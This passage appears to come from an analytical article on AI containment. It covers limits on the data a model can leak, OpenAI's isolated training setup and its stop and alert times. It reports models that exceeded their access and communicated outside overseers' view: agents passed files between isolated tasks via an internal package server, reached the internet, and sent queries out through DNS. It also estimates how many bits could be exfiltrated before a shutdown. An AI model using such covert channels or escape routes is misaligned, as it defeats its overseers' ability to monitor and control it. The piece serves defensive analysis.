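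Limits on volume also work better with rules about which messages may leave. Rinberg and colleagues recommend fixed formats, quotas on content, and a rule that every message leaving a server that runs the model must answer an incoming request. A hijacked server could then send messages only after someone outside had sent it a request. An accomplice with an ordinary account could still send one, so they also suggest checking customers' identities.

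OpenAI aims for zero leaked bits during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sets different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically.

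A limit of zero holds only if the developer has found every channel, and OpenAI's defenses had gaps. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's models passed messages between supposedly isolated agents by writing files to an internal server for software packages. They also reached the internet through that server. On September 20, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. A single DNS lookup is small but could hold a 128-bit key written in 32 characters. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models until October 1 and added two further barriers. It has since used its strongest models to attack its own defenses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these attacks found new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks,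 among other things.

The limit on leaked bits can't be zero once OpenAI's staff use a model for their work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring, particularly for models that send confidential data to unauthorized destinations.

OpenAI's published figures for containment are measured in time. *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of monitors detecting worrying activity. Neither gives a limit in bits, nor does the Japanese summary of the November document.

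The number of bits a model can leak in a given time depends on how fast it can send them. If it could send a million bits per second, it could leak 35 million bits in 35 seconds, which is about 0.0004 percent of a trillion-parameter model, or more than 270,000 keys. The 35 seconds start only once someone or something has decided to stop the job. In the September incident, the monitors flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. At the same assumed rate, a model could still leak only about 0.1 percent of the weights in 2.5 hours.
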